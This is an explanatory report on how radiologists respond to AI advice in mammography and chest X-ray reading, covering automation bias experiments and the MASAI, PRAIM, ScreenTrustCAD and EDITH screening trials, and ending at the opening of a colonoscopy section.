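Lawmakers often hope that reviewers will catch a tool's mistakes if they can see the reasons for its advice. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 92 radiologists, who gave a BI-RADS rating to each breast in 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

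In one experiment, one group of radiologists saw only the software's suggestion. A second group could also open a heat map, which coloured the areas that had supposedly led to the suggestion. A third group could open the heat map and a chart of how features such as the shape and margin of a mass had contributed. In another experiment, all the radiologists had both explanations, but some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both.

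None of this significantly changed the number of errors. Across all groups, 78% of ratings were correct when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

The radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the chart would help someone who studied it. The heat map had a fairer test, but it is a weak check on the software because it shows where the supposed evidence is, not whether the software interpreted it correctly. With only 92 people in seven groups, the researchers could also have missed a moderate benefit.

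The radiologists' ratings were correct 64% of the time, while the suggestions were correct 73% of the time. When the radiologists rejected a suggestion, their own rating was correct only 30% of the time. Per 100 ratings, they corrected seven or eight wrong suggestions and replaced about 16 correct ones with wrong ratings. Most participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so specialists in breast screening might have done better.

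### Errors made by real software

Advice invented for an experiment may contain errors that real software would not make. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand used a commercial product from Lunit and left its errors as they were. They selected old screening mammograms from 758 women in Stockholm, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, working in pairs, read the mammograms without AI and then again with it at least six weeks later. Each pair discussed any image that either reader had flagged before deciding whether to recall the woman.

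| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, years earlier | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The first change happened without any AI. Nobody had told the study radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but the researchers think they gradually noticed that cancers were common and became quicker to recall women. Radiologists in ordinary screening see cancer in only a few of every thousand images and use a different threshold for recall.

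When the radiologists saw the AI results, their mix of errors became more like the software's. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women but found 23 fewer cancers. In this group of women, that would be an improvement only if a missed cancer were less than about three times as harmful as an unnecessary recall, which few doctors would accept. Ordinary screening involves far more healthy women, but the trade-off there cannot be calculated from these figures because the radiologists would start from a different threshold for recall.

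The software mostly led the radiologists to drop suspicions of cancer. One reader changed 66 decisions from positive to negative and two from negative to positive, while the other changed 102 and four. Most of the dropped suspicions were false, but 25 of the 66 and 32 of the 102 were cancers. The readers dismissed subtle signs, such as a distortion in the breast tissue, more readily than calcium deposits, which are easier to point to. Their average reading time also fell from 21 to 13 seconds, which could mean that they worked more efficiently or that they searched less carefully.

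For *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with Lunit's software. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity dropped from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. They also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

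In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Hall quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less and paused less often when the software failed to mark the right area. This is plausible, but the change in eye movements was small compared with the fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the tumour but dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

In the 14 cases where the software wrongly marked healthy women, radiologists raised fewer false alarms with its advice than without it (specificity rose from 21% to 39%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that may help explain this. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area in a healthy woman when working unaided. After the software marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two readers still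 marked anything. The researchers counted any score of 10 or more as positive, but a reader may well find a score of 35 reassuring. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a threshold of 40 for the same company's software, and this image would have counted as clear in their study.

The software's mistakes in this experiment were real, but the researchers had deliberately collected them, so it was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. A less selective experiment at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands gave a more favourable result. Researchers tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer (Technology Networks). According to RSNA (2025), the radiological society whose journal published the work, AI support made the radiologists more accurate and helped them spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. The two results are compatible, because a tool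 can help on average and still do serious harm in the cases it gets wrong.

All of these experiments showed radiologists false all-clears far more often than they would see them in screening. About 0.4% of North American women who are screened have cancer, according to Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If software missed 31% of those cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of healthy women, as Lunit's did in the Stockholm study, only about one all-clear in 800 would be for a woman with cancer. Radiologists might therefore trust an all-clear even more in screening than in an experiment. Wolfe also notes that the rarer something is, the more often people searching for it miss it when it is there, with or without software.

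### When radiologists make too little of good advice

The largest of these experiments points to the opposite fault. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays. The advice consisted of probabilities from CheXpert, a real model trained on 224,316 X-rays. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both.

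Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, and "accuracy" here means agreement with that opinion. The main results were similar when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways.

The model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining its prediction with a radiologist's in the best possible way would have raised the AUC to 0.88. But the radiologists who saw the model's predictions were no more accurate on average than those who didn't, even though they moved their estimates towards them. Seeing the clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced the radiologists' average distance from the experts' answer by 4%, a small but statistically significant improvement.

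The advice had little effect on average because its gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the model gave a very low probability of an abnormality and got worse when it gave a middling one. The advice also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that there was no abnormality.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The researchers' model says that

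log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's result is when the disease is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and measures that strength after allowing for what she has already seen on the image.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. A low opinion of the tool does not seem to explain why they gave it too little weight, since only 16% said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate.

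### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A radiologist looks for a shadow on each X-ray, and software that responds partly to the same shadow flags some of the images.

| What the radiologist sees | With the disease | Without it | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and flag | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| Shadow, no flag | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Flag, no shadow | 8 | 36 | 18% |
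| Neither | 12 | 684 | 2% |

Of the 260 patients with a shadow, 80 have the disease, so a shadow alone means a risk of 31%. The software flags 80% of people with the disease and 16% of people without it, so a flag is five times as likely in someone who has the disease. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence multiplies the odds by five, from 80:180 to 400:180, which is a risk of 69%. The actual risk for a patient with both a shadow and a flag is 40%, because much of the information in the flag is that there is a shadow, which she already knew.

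If there is a flag but no shadow, the same method gives her a risk of 12%, but the actual risk is 18%. The software must have reacted to something she did not see, so the flag is stronger evidence than usual.

If she also gives the flag only half the weight it deserves (b = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by about 2.2 instead of 5. Her estimate becomes 50% for a patient with a shadow and a flag, and 6% for a patient with only a flag. She still overestimates the risk when the flag repeats information she already has, and underestimates it even more when the flag adds new information.

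If the radiologist recommends an invasive test whenever she puts the risk above 45%, she correctly decides against it for the patient with the shadow before she sees the flag, when her estimate is 31%. After seeing the flag, she raises her estimate to 50% and wrongly recommends the test. The flag was useful information, but it made her decision worse because she counted the evidence she shares with the AI twice. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight cannot make a decision worse by itself, because the radiologist's estimate then moves in the right direction but not far enough.

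### Dividing the cases instead of assisting with all of them

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI, given how the radiologists actually behaved and the cost of their time. Most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would be to let the AI decide the cases where it was very confident and to show its predictions to a radiologist in the rest.

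In this arrangement, the AI's prediction determines who handles the case. If the model predicts that an X-ray is almost certainly clear, a radiologist might never see it. If the prediction is middling, the X-ray might go to a radiologist who isn't shown the prediction, because showing radiologists middling predictions did the most harm.

This conflicts with how hospitals use the technology, because most approved tools only support a doctor's decision. It would also prevent radiologists from using a patient's history to correct the model's confident mistakes. The conclusion depends on the radiologists' errors in combining the evidence. The researchers found that if radiologists could learn to combine it properly, many more cases should go to radiologists assisted by the model. The participants had read about the model's accuracy and seen 50 examples of its output before they started, so a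 short introduction was evidently not enough to teach them.

### Experience is a poor guide to who benefits

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for a way to identify which radiologists AI helps, so that a hospital might give it only to them. They used data on 140 of the radiologists in the same experiment and measured how far each one's estimates were from the experts' on a scale of 0 to 100. With AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better than without it. For deciding whether an X-ray was abnormal, the range was 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

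Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Nor did their accuracy without it. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between lower unaided accuracy and greater benefit when they measured both on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used different cases for each. Using the same cases can be misleading because a radiologist who has an unlucky run on 30 unaided cases will probably do better on the next reading even without AI, and that improvement can be mistaken for a benefit of AI.

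Larger errors in the AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate overall and on half of the individual conditions.

Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether experience protects readers from wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Dratsch and colleagues also found that novices were the most easily led towards a false alarm. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, and the readers whom Taib and colleagues misled had a median of 14 years in the job.

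Experience may protect people better against false marks than against missing ones, because an expert can examine a mark and reject it, but an all-clear doesn't show them where to look. This explanation would fit most of the results, but nobody seems to have tested it directly, and the aneurysm experiment had very few readers at each level of experience.

### How the same reader can trust too much and too little

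In the two BI-RADS experiments, the same radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. They could not reliably tell which was which, so urging them to trust the software either more or less would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

As the shadow example shows, this can happen even when the radiologist's attitude stays the same. She applies the same rule to every flag, so she responds too strongly when a flag repeats evidence she already has and too weakly when it adds new evidence.

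Readers may not be especially deferential to machines. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readers' decisions after an AI first reader with their decisions after a human one. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI reading first (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

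Radiologists can become less accurate when advice is wrong without trusting the advice too much. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases and a radiologist in 80%, and she cannot tell which cases the tool gets wrong. She would do best to follow it every time. If an experiment included only the cases the tool got wrong, she would catch none of its errors, even though following the tool halves her mistakes overall. For patients, the important figure is the total number of mistakes made when the tool errs as often as it does in ordinary use. The field trials of breast screening set out to measure this.

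## Breast cancer screening: from early detection software to the Swedish trial

Clinics have used software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms since the late 1990s, so two generations of the technology have been studied in real screening. Researchers who studied the older software in the United States found no clear benefit. Newer software has done better in European trials, but most of these trials compare whole screening programmes and do not measure what the radiologist adds to the software.

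### Computer-aided detection in US clinics

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, soon began paying extra for its use. A radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram unaided, then check the software's marks and decide which, if any, deserved another look.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covers 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 US facilities. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during the study. Specificity there fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance. Even if the rise was real, the trade-off was poor, because if five women in every 1,000 have cancer, the software would have helped find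 one more cancer in about 5,500 women while causing about 170 additional false alarms.

Most of those mammograms were on film, and radiologists might have needed time to get used to the software. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Constance Lehman and colleagues therefore compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it. Neither study assigned the software at random, so clinics that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways, but both studies were large and neither showed a clear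 gain.

False marks probably explain much of this. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier British study in which the older type of software made 1.59 false marks per woman. That is about 1,590 false marks per 1,000 women, of whom perhaps five have cancer. A radiologist who follows up 2% of the false marks will recall up to 32 more healthy women, roughly the increase that Fenton and colleagues found. To avoid this, she has to dismiss nearly every mark, and doing that all day will probably lead her to dismiss some correct ones too.

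These results are now history. The Google software that Warren and colleagues tested made 0.12 false marks per woman, about a thirteenth as many.

### Three ways to use the newer software

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each scan, a practice called double reading. If either finds the scan suspicious, a consensus meeting (arbitration in Britain) usually decides whether to recall the woman. Programmes can use newer software at different points in this process, and that choice determines which of the software's mistakes a person can correct.

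| Workflow | What the software does | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Gives each scan a risk score that determines whether one or two radiologists read it, and may also mark suspicious areas | Radiologists can clear a scan with a high score or recall a woman with a low one. If a single radiologist clears a low-scoring scan, no second reader checks it. |
| Replacing the second reader | Gives its own opinion alongside that of one radiologist | The meeting can dismiss a flag from either. If both clear the scan, nobody else looks. |
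| Warning after an all-clear | Stays silent until a radiologist clears a scan that it rates as highly suspicious | The radiologist can accept or reject the warning. If she accepts it, the meeting can still decide against a recall. |

In all three workflows, people can reject the software's alarms, and the software cannot recall a woman by itself. Its all-clears get less scrutiny, especially when it replaces a reader or reduces the number of readers. The warning system adds a check without removing a human one, so it can catch cancers that readers miss but saves little work on its own.

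Some researchers suggest going further, by letting software read first and sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discusses a Norwegian study that proposes this, based on 30,724 three-dimensional breast scans. On past scans, the approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, since no radiologist would have read those scans to catch the software's errors.

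### MASAI: the Swedish randomised trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of using AI to sort mammograms by risk. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

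The software, Transpara, rated each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that using the software this way reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The AI group therefore needed about 1.1 readings per woman, compared with two for double reading.

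Removing so many second readings could have led to more missed cancers. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, hence the widely reported 12% reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with effects from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and two identical programmes would often differ by 11 by chance.

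The researchers designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. They decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The upper limit of 18% met that test, but by a rough calculation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed it past 20%.

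MASAI therefore shows that a programme can do much less reading without a large increase in interval cancers, but not that the software reduces them. For a health service short of radiologists, the first finding may justify a change.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, and specificity did not fall. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. If the software had simply made radiologists recall more women, the false-positive rate would have risen too.

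### Whether the extra cancers mattered

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman or been noticed by her. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and radiotherapy that do her no good. Doctors usually cannot tell which tumours are harmless, so they treat nearly every one they find.

Overdiagnosis makes sensitivity look better, because each harmless tumour counts as a cancer that screening successfully found. In MASAI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to the expert panel. If interval cancers count as the missed cases, sensitivity is:

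6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI

5.0/(5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0% without AI

The published 73.8% differs slightly because these rates are rounded. If the AI group had had the other group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more tumours at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers.

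Random assignment means that both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. So for every seven extra cancers found at screening, roughly one fewer appeared before the next screen, and the other six would have appeared later or never. Even the small reduction in interval cancers is statistically uncertain.

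The expert panel argues that most of the additional detections were a real benefit, because the cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors hope to catch such cancers early, but slow-growing tumours that would never have done harm can look the same.

The types of interval cancer give some support to the optimistic view. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 compared with 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 compared with 48), and fewer that were not luminal A, a slow-growing type (43 compared with 59). If these differences are real, the software helped radiologists find some dangerous tumours in time. However, Gommers and colleagues report the differences only descriptively, and the numbers are small.

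Later screening rounds could help settle the question. If the software mainly found dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group at the next rounds, and the two groups' totals should converge. An excess that persisted for many years would point to overdiagnosis.

### PRAIM: a warning after the radiologist's all-clear

The German study PRAIM shows in more detail how radiologists respond to the software. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use software from the company Vara. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

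The software tagged more than half of all scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had what the researchers call a safety net. The radiologist first read each scan with no suspicious areas marked. If she cleared a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious, a warning marked the suspicious area, and she had to accept or reject the warning.

| In the AI group | Women |
|---|---|
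| Screened | 260,739 |
| Scan rated highly suspicious by the software | 3,959 |
| Warning shown after a radiologist cleared the scan | 2,233 |
| Warning accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists changed their minds after 48% of the warnings. These reversals occurred in only about one in 240 screenings but accounted for 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Of the women recalled after a warning, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women in the group. Radiologists could evidently reconsider a scan they had just declared clear, and find cancers by doing so.

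Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be a slight overstatement, because two radiologists read every scan and the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Sixty-one of the 204 were in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, and the study does not show how many of those rejections were correct. If all of them were, the radiologists missed no cancers and spared many women a recall, but they missed about 219 cancers if the disease was as common among these women as among those whose warnings they accepted. Another 536 women were not recalled even though a radiologist had accepted the warning, nearly half of all accepted warnings. The researchers planned to check the rejected warnings against cancers diagnosed over the following two to three years.

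PRAIM also recorded what happened when radiologists disagreed with a "normal" tag. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite this tag, and 20 of them (about 1%) had cancer. By the rule for unequal harms, these recalls did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. But only 82 of these women had a biopsy, so for most the harm was a further examination and some days of worry.

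The PRAIM researchers simulated letting the software clear every scan it tagged as normal. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study. Radiologists in PRAIM therefore contributed very little by checking the scans that the software most confidently classified as normal.

### How firm the German result is

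Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were about the same.

This estimate depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for the easy scans tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a convenient zoom function. This left the control group with more of the suspicious scans. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only about 8%.

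The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given which radiologists were involved and how the software had tagged the scan. The result held up under several other methods. It is still less secure than one from a randomised trial, since the radiologists may have chosen scans for reasons the researchers did not record.

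Another concern is that more than half of the overall increase came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could have been chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overdiagnosis, but point out that some of the in situ cancers might otherwise have become invasive before anyone found them.

### ScreenTrustCAD: software as the second reader

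In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, nearly 55,000 women had their mammograms read by two radiologists and by software from Lunit. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that the radiologists did not see the software's results when they first read the scans. A scan that the software flagged went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it.

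Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women, rather than on groups that might differ by chance. One radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. But the software did not actually replace either radiologist, and radiologists might read differently if they knew that no colleague would check the scan.

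AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the study's researchers were also concerned about the meeting, where radiologists reviewing the software's flags agreed with it too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice have found both problems.

The researchers later compared women flagged only by the software with women flagged only by a radiologist. Radiologists at the meeting recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by the software, but cancer was more common among those they recalled. This suggests that they required more evidence before acting on a flag from the software. It doesn't prove that they dismissed too many of these flags, because they may have recalled the clearest cases and been right to dismiss the rest.

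### Why a better programme does not prove a better reviewer

MASAI, PRAIM and ScreenTrustCAD mainly compare screening with and without software, which leaves open how the software would have done alone.

Suppose that two radiologists find 50 cancers in 10,000 women and recall 250 women. A new programme, in which radiologists review the software's flags, finds 60 cancers with the same number of recalls. The new programme is clearly better, but the improvement could have different causes.

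| | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Old programme, two radiologists | 50 | 250 |
| New programme, software reviewed by radiologists | 60 | 250 |
| If the software had decided alone: first possibility | 52 | 400 |
| If the software had decided alone: second possibility | 68 | 260 |

In the first possibility, the radiologists increased the number of cancers detected by eight and prevented 150 recalls. In the second, they reduced the number detected by eight and prevented only ten recalls. A trial that compares only the old and new programmes would show the same improvement in either case.

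The AI group in MASAI also differed from the control group in the number of readers, the marks on the images and the risk scores, so the results cannot show which of these helped. Radiologists may have looked more carefully at scans with a score of 10, or the marks may have drawn their attention to tumours they would have overlooked. A hospital that adopted the triage without the marks might get a different result.

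Lehnen and colleagues come closer to separating what the radiologists and the software each contributed. At a German screening unit, they added Transpara as a third reader for 15,356 women. Of the 115 cancers found, radiologists alone would have found 105 and the software alone would have flagged 102. The radiologists found 13 cancers that the software missed, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The software flagged ten that both radiologists missed. Nine of these were invasive, and all nine had features typical of the slower-growing luminal A type.

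This study also shows how much the meeting filtered the software's advice. The software flagged 1,223 women, and the people at the meeting recalled 424 of them, including all 102 with a known cancer. The researchers counted the other 799 as healthy because they were not sent for further tests, so some of them may have had cancer.

### Correct warnings that people dismissed

Warren and colleagues used the records of 45,602 women, after exclusions, who were screened at two London centres, mostly in 2016. They had more than three years of follow-up, so they could see which of the women dismissed at arbitration later turned out to have cancer. The researchers replaced the second reader's original decision with that of Google's software. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then redid the arbitration for any case that needed it, with the software's marks on the images.

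Before arbitration, either the first reader or the software had flagged 32% of the cancers that would later surface between screens, and 34% of those that radiologists would find at the next screen. With two human readers, the figures were 15% and 13%. The software had therefore flagged many cancers years before anyone diagnosed them. The arbitration meeting dismissed most of these early flags, leaving only 9% and 8% of the cancers flagged, not much more than the 6% and 5.5% with two human readers.

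In all, the readers dismissed 93 correct flags from the software. Of these, 13 were for cancers found at the original screening, 28 were for interval cancers, and 52 were for cancers found at the next screening. The readers also correctly dismissed 2,307 of the 3,124 flags on healthy women.

About 96% of these dismissals were therefore right, which is a very good result if a false alarm and a missed cancer count equally. But the readers avoided only about 25 false alarms for each cancer they missed, so the dismissals did more harm than good if missing one of these cancers is more than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. It is hard to judge how much worse a missed cancer is, because many of the cancers were found only at the next screen, and some of those women may have lost little by waiting.

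A rough calculation from the published figures is less favourable. The software flagged about 105 of the 371 women whose cancers were found later, and the process kept about 25 of those flags (24%). It also kept 817 of the 3,124 flags on healthy women (26%). For cancers that the original screening had missed, the readers therefore seem to have been no better than chance at telling the software's correct flags from its false alarms. They did much better on cancers that the original radiologists had already found without the software.

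### Why the readers dismissed them

Some of the 93 dismissals were reasonable. The researchers could check the location of the cancer in 84 cases, and in 36 of these the software had marked the wrong place, so a reader who examined the marked area would have found nothing there. In another 20 cases, the software had marked the cancer but also other areas, which may have made the correct mark less convincing.

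Even a mark in the right place may not help if the reader can see nothing unusual. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Norwegian researchers reviewed 120 interval cancers whose earlier scans had received the software's highest score. The software had marked the right place in 93 of them, but in 37 of those 93, reviewers who knew where the cancer later appeared still saw no sign of it on the earlier scan. If a consensus meeting has to point to something on the image to justify a recall, it will probably dismiss such cases.

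Earlier mammograms may also have led the readers to reject correct advice from the software. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the software. The readers knew that the software did not use these images, and said that the images had often affected their decisions. Comparing images normally helps, because a suspicious area that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. Earlier images probably helped with many of the 2,307 correct dismissals too, and the study does not separate these effects.

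Consensus meetings made similar mistakes before software was involved. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* examined a programme with two human readers. Women whose cases a meeting had dismissed were more likely to develop cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared. Radiologists may therefore dismiss subtle findings in general, not just those that software flags.

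The London readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. They had little experience with the tool, and 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" it. They suggested that feedback on which flags had turned out to be cancers would help them know when to trust it. Warren and colleagues also propose showing the software's confidence in each mark, which the readers could not see, and sending the highest-confidence flags straight to recall without arbitration. This would prevent people from dismissing correct flags, but also from stopping false ones.

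Dismissals also affect the workload. Replacing the second reader with software cut the number of screen readings by 46%, including the scans that the software could not handle. But arbitrations more than doubled at one centre and rose by 22% at the other. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the researchers estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%, respectively.

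### What the UK trial could settle

The UK has so far been more cautious than these results might suggest. In June 2026, Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reported on an evaluation of 17 ways to use AI in British screening. The best combination used software to replace the second reader and to provide an extra check. According to the article, the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI in the national programme.

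A large trial called EDITH is meant to provide stronger evidence. The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced in February 2025 that nearly 700,000 women would take part. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI products would be tested from April 2025, but the trial did not receive ethical approval until that November.

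The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Researchers will randomise whole clinic days, so all women who attend a centre on the same day will have their scans read the same way. Women will be included unless they opt out. The researchers will also compare the cost of using two human readers with the cost of replacing the second reader with AI or using AI to sort scans.

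A trial of this size could estimate the effect on interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did. If the women were split evenly into two groups, the interval cancer rate without AI matched Sweden's, and the ratio was again 0.88, the 95% interval would run from about 0.78 to 0.99, which would just rule out no effect. If the women were split among three workflows instead, the interval for comparing two of them would run from about 0.76 to 1.02, which would include no effect. Randomising by day makes the estimate somewhat less precise, but the UK screens women every three years rather than every two, so there should be more interval cancers to count.

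Using several products at many centres should also show whether the benefits depend on one company's software or on local conditions. Such dependence is a concern. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that when researchers ran Google's software on current cases at 12 London sites, it recalled more women than they had planned. They adjusted its threshold after two weeks, but it still recalled more women than the human readers did.

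EDITH will again mainly compare whole programmes. The trial also includes a smaller study of test accuracy, which could show more about the reviewers if it records the software's result and each reader's decision before arbitration, and then follows the women sent home. Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at the University of Cambridge who worked on the London study, told O'Hare that the London findings will help determine how EDITH handles scans that a person considers negative and the software marks as positive.

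A direct test would randomly assign scans flagged only by the software either to arbitration or straight to recall. Researchers could then count the cancers missed through arbitration and the unnecessary recalls it prevented, without waiting years to learn what happened to the women who were not recalled.

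## Colonoscopy: polyp detection software and doctors' unaided skill

A doctor performing a colonoscopy has to judge moving video while steering the camera, whereas a radiologist can look at a mammogram as many times as she likes. Researchers have tested polyp detection software in dozens of randomised trials. A study from Poland raised the concern that doctors who get used to the software may be worse at finding polyps when it is switched off.

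### A box on live video

The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for polyps, which are small growths, while withdrawing it. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so she removes them during the examination. The software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it.

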